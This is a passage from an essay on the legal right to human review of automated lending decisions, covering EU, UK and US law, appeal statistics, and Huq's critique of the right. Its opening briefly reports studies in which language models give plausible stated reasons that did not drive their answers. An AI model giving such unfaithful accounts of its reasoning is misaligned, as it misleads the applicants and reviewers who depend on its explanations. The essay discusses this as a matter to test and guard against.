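Other results are more encouraging. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A. GPT-4o-mini systematically contradicted itself on 13% of pairs, giving a plausible argument each time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning did so on 0.04%. However, this test detects only one kind of unfaithfulness, and the same Claude model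 usually left out the hints.

Emmons and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, found that a model's written reasoning is a better guide to what influenced its answer when the task is too hard for the model to do without it. Recommending refusal for someone with a large unpaid loan is probably not that hard, so the model may not need to write down what influenced it. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

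A plausible reason that played no part in the decision is legally inadequate because it doesn't describe the procedure "actually applied". A bank can test whether a stated reason mattered by changing it and rerunning the case many times, because outputs vary. Suppose the stated reason is an unpaid loan. If the model recommends refusal in 92 of 100 runs with the loan and 91 of 100 without it, the loan almost certainly made little difference. If refusals fall from 92 to 15, the loan mattered. The test can miss a real reason when another reason would have been enough for refusal by itself, so the bank should also remove reasons in combination.

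A safer design keeps the language model out of the decision. A scoring model estimates the risk, ordinary code lists the inputs that mattered, and the language model only turns that list into a letter in plain English. The language model could still add something false, but an employee or another program can check the letter against the list.

Human reviewers' explanations can also be wrong. Psychologists have known since at least the 1970s that people give confident, mistaken accounts of why they did things. An underwriter's written reasons don't prove what persuaded them, although the lender can check which documents the underwriter opened.

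### The Consumer Credit Directive

Article 18 of the new Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), gives borrowers in the EU a broader right. It applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data", even if that processing isn't the sole basis of the decision.

Under the directive, an applicant has a right to a review if software processed their data as part of the assessment, which must be true of nearly all consumer lending now. This avoids much of the argument about whether an underwriter's role was meaningful. In the case of the underwriter who signed 500 credit memos without changing any, each applicant's right to a review under the GDPR depends on what the underwriter did with that applicant's memo.

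The borrower can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also express their view and request a review of the assessment and the decision. If the lender refuses credit, it must tell the applicant without delay, disclose any automated processing, and explain the right to human assessment and how to contest the result. Where relevant, it must also refer the applicant to debt advice.

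The reviewer can check the decision against some rules in the directive. When assessing creditworthiness, a lender can't use health data, other special category data or information from social networks, and it can't rely on credit history alone.

It also limits how generous a reviewer can be, because the lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed. According to the preamble, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, even a positive assessment doesn't oblige the lender to make a loan, so a review need not lead to credit.

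Article 18 sets no deadline for the review and no criteria for the reviewer. It also gives borrowers a right to "request and obtain" an explanation but only to "request" a review, so a lender might argue that it need not act on the request. That reading seems wrong, because the review is part of the human intervention that the borrower has a right to "obtain". In *Los derechos del consumidor*, Guillem Izquierdo nevertheless thinks these guarantees may do little for consumers.

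The directive protects only consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession. If the self-employed designer wanted the card for business expenses, the directive wouldn't apply, although the GDPR still would. The directive also doesn't cover the frozen account, which involved no assessment of creditworthiness.

The directive required EU countries to pass the necessary laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). Most missed the first deadline. The European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states for failing to report that they had fully transposed the directive into national law, according to the Cyprus News Agency (CNA). On 1 October 2026, it called on Cyprus and 15 others to complete the transposition (Κωστάκη, 2026, *Αιτιολογημένη γνώμη κατά Κύπρου και 15 κ-μ για μη κοινοποίηση μεταφοράς οδηγίας*).

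Austria's new consumer credit law took effect on 20 November, according to *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026), a press release from the retail trade association Handelsverband. Germany's took effect the same day and covers small loans and "buy now, pay later" offers, according to Verbraucherzentrale NRW's *Neues Kreditrecht ab 20. November 2026*. Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar el crédito al consumo* (2026) reported in early October that the new guarantees were not yet in force in Spain and that the Commission had given the country two months to adapt its consumer credit rules.

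The delay matters because a directive doesn't by itself impose duties on private companies. Until a country passes its own law, a borrower generally can't enforce Article 18 against a bank. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but they can't invent a review procedure. The borrower can still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR if the decision was solely automated.

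### Reasons without review in the United States

US federal law gives refused applicants a strong right to reasons but no general right to have a person reconsider the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rules that implement it, a lender normally has 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't just say that the applicant's score was too low.

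If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it and explain the applicant's rights to get a free copy and dispute errors. The agency usually has 30 days to investigate a dispute.

These duties apply whether software or a person refused the application, so in that respect they are broader than Article 22. An American designer would learn about the stranger's loan, have the agency remove it and apply again, and could then get the card without anyone at the lender reviewing the first decision. If the file was accurate and the designer wanted someone to consider the new contract, the lender could decline.

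Some states have gone further, but mostly not for banks:

- California's rules on automated decisions, which businesses have to follow from January 2027, let people opt out of such decisions in areas that include lending, unless the business offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. But the underlying privacy law exempts data covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy, and that includes most of what a lender collects from someone applying for personal credit.
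- Minnesota's privacy law lets people question the result of significant profiling, learn the reason and get a new evaluation if the data were wrong. It exempts banks and credit unions.
- Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, included lending and offered an appeal with human review where technically feasible. It treated banks as compliant if their regulators already examined them under substantially equivalent rules. The state postponed the law in 2025, before it had taken effect.

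These exemptions avoid giving banks two sets of rules on the same subject. But the federal rules that apply instead contain no equivalent right to a human reviewer, so a bank customer can have less protection than an online shop's customer.

### How often people ask, and how often decisions change

There seem to be no published figures on how many people ask European or British lenders for human intervention, or how often it changes the result. The ICO cites a survey in which 91% of UK adults were concerned about computers making important decisions without human input, but people who are concerned may never request a review. According to datenschutz notizen, the privacy group noyb organised requests from 2,440 people to the credit agency CRIF, but these were requests for data rather than for a review.

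American health insurance offers a rough comparison. Under Medicare Advantage, private insurers cover older and disabled people. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reported in 2025 that these insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part, so appeals changed about one refusal in ten. In the Affordable Care Act insurance marketplaces, people appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims that year, and insurers upheld 56% of the refusals they reconsidered.

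Neither set of figures separates automated decisions from human ones. People have much more reason to appeal a refused operation than a refused credit card, and patients often have a doctor to argue their case. The share of lending decisions that customers challenge is therefore probably closer to the lower figure.

The ICO wants firms to monitor the results of these reviews, since frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system. This is useful, but the reversal rate can differ from the error rate because not everyone asks for a review. Suppose a lender automatically refuses 8,000 people, 40 of them wrongly. If 10% of those 40 ask for a review, along with 1% of everyone else, the lender gets about 84 requests, and 36 wrong refusals are never reviewed. Perfect reviewers would reverse four decisions, or about 5% of those they reviewed, although only 0.5% of the original refusals were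 wrong.

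## Whether the right still holds if the AI is more accurate

The right to human review looks hard to defend if reviewers make more mistakes than the software they review. The objection goes like this:

1. The right exists to correct errors.
2. The AI makes fewer errors than any reviewer.
3. Review therefore makes decisions worse, and the law should drop the right.

It is already plausible that AI is more accurate than people in some fields. A large car lender's algorithm outperformed its underwriters. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites a 2017 study of US bail decisions, which estimated that a model could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. An essay in Just Security predicts that AI systems will become so much better than people that human intervention will make public services worse, which would bring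 the individual's right to human review into conflict with the public interest.

Both premises are only partly true, but some of the costs behind the objection are real.

### A right to a better machine

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) gives the fullest version of the objection. Huq considers four possible grounds for the right: overall accuracy, a person's interest in taking part and giving reasons, a duty to make reasoned and individual decisions, and wider effects such as the concentration of power. He concludes that none of them supports a general right to a human decision. The article is about governments, but much of its reasoning also applies to private lenders.

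Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. A conscientious official investigated and found the error. But Huq argues that a right of appeal is also open to people whose refusals were correct, whom Huq calls "Elizabeth Taylors", and that reviewers can't reliably tell the two groups apart.

Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 applicants, 20 of whom it would have accepted if it had known the facts. Ten of those 20 ask for a review, and so do 90 of the others. If reviewers reverse seven of the ten wrong refusals but also 10% of the 90 correct refusals, they fix seven errors and create nine. Review would reduce errors only if reviewers wrongly reversed fewer than seven of the 90.

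Huq has evidence that this happens, including studies in which probation officers made risk predictions less accurate by overriding them. The evidence from sentencing is weaker. After the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, nearly doubling in some places. But a sentence can't be checked against a later outcome, so the wider spread doesn't prove that more sentences were wrong.

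Huq also argues that if a model lacks an important fact, the organisation should add it to the model for everyone. Correcting one case at a time may delay that fix.

The article therefore proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". Besides matching its confidence to its accuracy, a well-calibrated system must avoid flawed training data, meet industry standards, and respect due process, privacy and equality. Huq would also keep machines out of decisions that involve moral judgement or have no measurable outcome to predict.

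This right has the big advantage that it would help people who never complain, but it might do little for the designer whose credit file contained a stranger's loan. Huq holds that a mistaken result is not in itself a wrong, and that what matters is whether the system was flawed. A lender that wrongly refuses only 0.5% of applicants could pass that test, leaving the designer without a remedy for an error that anyone could confirm by comparing two dates of birth. The designer also can't tell from one refusal whether the system works well, because that takes data on thousands of decisions, which the lender has and applicants don't.

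Nothing forces a choice between the two rights, since a lender can repair its model and also reconsider the designer's application.

### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, in addition to system-wide regulation. They base it on due process, the legal tradition that people should get notice of a decision against them and a fair chance to answer it. They describe four ways to design this right, depending on whether it uses fixed rules or flexible standards, and whether it guarantees only a procedure or also gives people substantive rights.

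One of their case studies is the US law on disputed credit card charges. A cardholder who objects in time can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. It would be odd to abolish that protection because billing software had become very accurate. The rare customer with a wrong charge would still need a way to make the issuer look at it.

The right to contest a decision also lets customers start a review themselves. Under triage, the firm chooses which cases a person reviews, and it may choose badly. Customers who can contest a decision don't have to persuade the firm that its triage is faulty before a person reviews their case.

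A second reason is that people have an interest in being heard. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, which is about courts, distinguishes between letting people contest a decision to correct errors and letting them contest it out of respect for their dignity. Something similar applies to credit. A refusal is partly a judgement about whether someone keeps their promises, based on records other people compiled. It seems reasonable to want to answer that judgement even if it doesn't change.

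Huq replies that a machine may respect dignity better than a person. Explaining your debts to a stranger can be humiliating, and the stranger may take a dislike to you. Users of one therapy chatbot found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. This is a good argument against forcing everyone through an interview, but the right to human review applies only when someone asks for it, so applicants who prefer to deal with software don't have to use it.

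The value of being heard depends partly on the model's accuracy, though. A hearing that can't change the result is a formality, and if everyone knew that a model was never wrong, a hearing could give an applicant little more than an explanation.

The third reason is that someone should be answerable for the decision. A reviewer can explain a refusal, and their employer can discipline them if they didn't read the file. But, as Green warned, having a reviewer can let an organisation avoid responsibility for a bad system. The customer needs the firm to answer for the result at least as much as they need an employee to sign it.

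All three reasons matter more when more is at stake. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues that vulnerable people should not be induced to give up basic rights, even if they would be better off by some utilitarian calculation. That argument is persuasive for a criminal trial, less so for a frozen bank account, and much less so for a credit card with a £1,000 limit.

### Two applicants with identical files

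Amira and Joe apply for the same loan. They have the same income, the same debts and three missed payments in the same months of last year. Amira missed hers while she was seriously ill and off work, but she has recovered and is back on full pay. Joe missed his because he was regularly spending more than he earned, and he still is. Neither explanation is in their files, so the scoring model gives both an 8% chance of falling behind, and the lender, which accepts only applicants below 5%, refuses both.

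The score could be perfectly calibrated. Suppose that 400 people have this file. 100 of them had a temporary problem that has ended, and 2% of those 100 will fall behind, compared with 10% of the other 300. That makes 32 of the 400, or 8%. A better model with the same data would still give Amira and Joe the same score, because nothing in the data distinguishes them.

The computer scientist Reuben Binns uses "individual justice" for the idea that people deserve to be assessed on their own circumstances, without generalising from earlier cases. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2019) points out that a model treats people with the same features identically, so even a model designed to be fair to individuals is judging small groups. A human reviewer can consider information the model never received.

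The main problem with the second premise is that Amira's appeal adds new evidence to the file. The AI may well make fewer errors than any underwriter working from the same file, but average accuracy on the original applications doesn't show which would judge the new evidence better. In the lending experiments, people were most useful when they had information the model lacked.

Amira still has to prove her story. Suppose 60 of the 100 people with temporary problems appeal, along with 60 others who invent an illness. If the reviewer can't tell them apart, the average risk among the 120 is 6%, which is still too high for the lender. Now suppose the reviewer asks for payslips showing that the applicant's pay stopped and later resumed. If all the honest applicants can provide them and only six of the others can, the average risk among those who pass falls to 2.7%. Huq is right that false appeals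 can defeat the purpose of review, but a reviewer who checks evidence can do much better than one who relies on sympathy. (In the EU, payslips are also safer than a doctor's letter because of the Consumer Credit Directive's ban on health data.)

The lender could instead add a question about illness to its application form, in line with Huq's argument, and it probably should. But the next applicant may have missed payments because a former partner emptied a joint account. The lender can't list every relevant event in advance, however many questions it adds. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too much on what is easy to quantify and leave out qualitative facts.

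Accuracy also doesn't settle which model should assess Amira. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) notes that a loan applicant may pass under one scoring rule and fail under another, for example because only one uses their postcode. Two models that are each correct for 95% of applicants can disagree on up to 10% of them.

Binns (2022) goes further in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, arguing that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice. That is harder to accept. An underwriter who approves Amira because of her payslips is also generalising, by assuming that people who return to work usually repay their debts. Amira needs a decision-maker that can take in a fact nobody planned for and judge its importance, and in principle that could be another AI.

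### An AI that hears the appeal

Suppose the lender gives appeals to a separate AI that is better at them than any employee. It reads whatever Amira sends, asks sensible questions, checks the payslips with her employer and can overturn the refusal. It also explains its reasons accurately, which current language models don't reliably do. An AI reviewer wouldn't satisfy the present law, which requires a person, but the example helps show which reasons for the right depend on the reviewer being human.

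| Reason for the right | Does the AI appeal satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Correcting errors | Yes, better than an employee would |
| Considering facts missing from the file | Yes |
| Power to contest the decision | Mostly, if the second AI is independent of the first |
| Being heard | Partly |
| Having someone answerable | Only if people remain responsible for the system |

An AI that reviews appeals is hard to make independent of the AI that made the decision, because the lender chooses both. If they were trained on similar data, the second may repeat the first one's mistakes. The lender could also make appeals harder to win by changing a single setting. With human reviewers, it would need many employees to go along with the policy, and any of them could report it. This protection is limited because employees do go along with bad policies, but an AI appeal lacks it unless someone outside the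 lender can inspect the system.

The AI is enough for Amira to be heard if she wanted her explanation to affect the result, but not if she wanted another person to understand what had happened to her. Huq doubts that a legal "hearing" makes sense without a person who at least reads the submissions, but also suggests that wanting a human listener may be little more than an aesthetic preference that our children might not share. The latter view seems too dismissive for a customer whose bank has frozen their wages, though it may be about right for someone refused a store card.

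The AI can't be held to account as an employee can, because it has no job to lose and can't be called to give evidence. The lender is still liable, and in the UK a named senior manager may have to explain how the appeals system works. So Amira has somebody to blame if the whole system is bad, but nobody who has considered her case and is prepared to defend the refusal.

People would also have to keep reviewing some appeals to find out whether the AI was more accurate than they were, and whether it stayed that way. The thought experiment assumes the AI is more accurate, but a real lender would need evidence.

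An AI appeal would therefore remove much of the practical case for a human reviewer, but not all of the case for the right. It would work well as an extra step before human review. Most people with a wrong entry in their file could get it corrected within minutes, and anyone who still wanted a human reviewer could ask for one.

### What the right costs

A right to review on request causes much less delay than a rule that an underwriter must approve every loan, because only the people who ask for review have to wait for it, and they already have the software's answer. Requests still form a queue, however, so people with weak cases can hold up people with strong ones. Fraudsters whose accounts a bank has correctly frozen also have a strong incentive to appeal.

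The effect on the price of credit depends on how many people ask for a review. In the earlier example, 1% of 8,000 applicants asked, and the reviews cost £2,400. If the lender lends £20 million, that is about 0.01% of the amount lent. If AI tools make requests so easy that 20% ask, and longer submissions double the cost of each review, the total rises to £96,000, or nearly 0.5%. On a one-year loan, that could noticeably raise the interest rate. If reviewers approve people who can't repay, that would add to the cost and harm some of those borrowers.

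The right also favours people who know how to complain. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, Huq imagines wealthy parents challenging low grades that their children deserved. If flawed human reviewers raise some of those grades, they add errors that benefit families who already had an advantage.

Human review could make outcomes less equal even if reviewers never made mistakes. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses loans to 100 confident customers and 100 who find official letters intimidating. If 20 of the first group and five of the second ask for a review, and reviewers correct every mistake they see, 80 confident customers and 95 of the others would still be wrongly refused. No one is worse off than before, but the lender now serves the two groups unequally. Binns similarly warns that people may not get an equal share of human judgement.

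Abolishing the right might not make things more equal, because wealthy customers can often get a person's attention without it. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" to describe elites getting human treatment while automated systems handle everyone else. For example, a private banking client can call their adviser about a refused loan even without a legal right to review, but most customers have no adviser.

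A lender can reduce the inequality by using each successful appeal to look for similar errors. If the designer shows that a credit agency mixed up two people with the same name, the lender can search its other refusals for mismatched dates of birth and correct those too. This would help people who never complained, and it partly answers Huq's worry that individual review gets in the way of fixing the system. Huq accepts that individual reviews might help diagnose such faults.

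### What public opinion can show

The figure of 91% of UK adults that the ICO cites comes from the 2024 wave of a government tracker survey on attitudes to data and AI. The ICO variously says that people have concerns that important decisions "could be made by computers without human input", that they "worry" about this, and that they are concerned that important decisions about them "will increasingly be made" this way. The third wording describes a trend rather than a possibility, and it refers to decisions about the respondents themselves. Someone may be relaxed about automated decisions in general but not about a decision on their own mortgage.

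On any of these wordings, the result shows that unease was very common in 2024. That matters to banks and regulators, because people may distrust a system they can't challenge. The result doesn't show how strongly people felt, whether they were thinking about credit, or whether they would wait longer or pay more to have a person involved. It also doesn't show whether they objected to the absence of a person or expected computers to make more mistakes. If they expected more mistakes, better evidence of accuracy might change their minds.

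A more useful survey would ask people to choose between software that is wrong once in 100 cases and an employee who is wrong three times in 100. It would then ask whether they wanted to be able to appeal to a person, because someone could sensibly choose the software and still want the appeal.

The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a commentary on Huq's article, suggests that public preferences may also shift over time from human decisions to AI ones. Even a stable majority preference for human decisions wouldn't prove that they were better. Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan. In 2018, the city gave in to community pressure and stopped using a model that was very good at predicting which water pipes were defective. The people who took over the choice found defective pipes far less often. A right to ask for a check would have been a much smaller concession, because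 the city could have kept using the model to choose where to dig while residents asked someone to inspect a pipe it had passed over.
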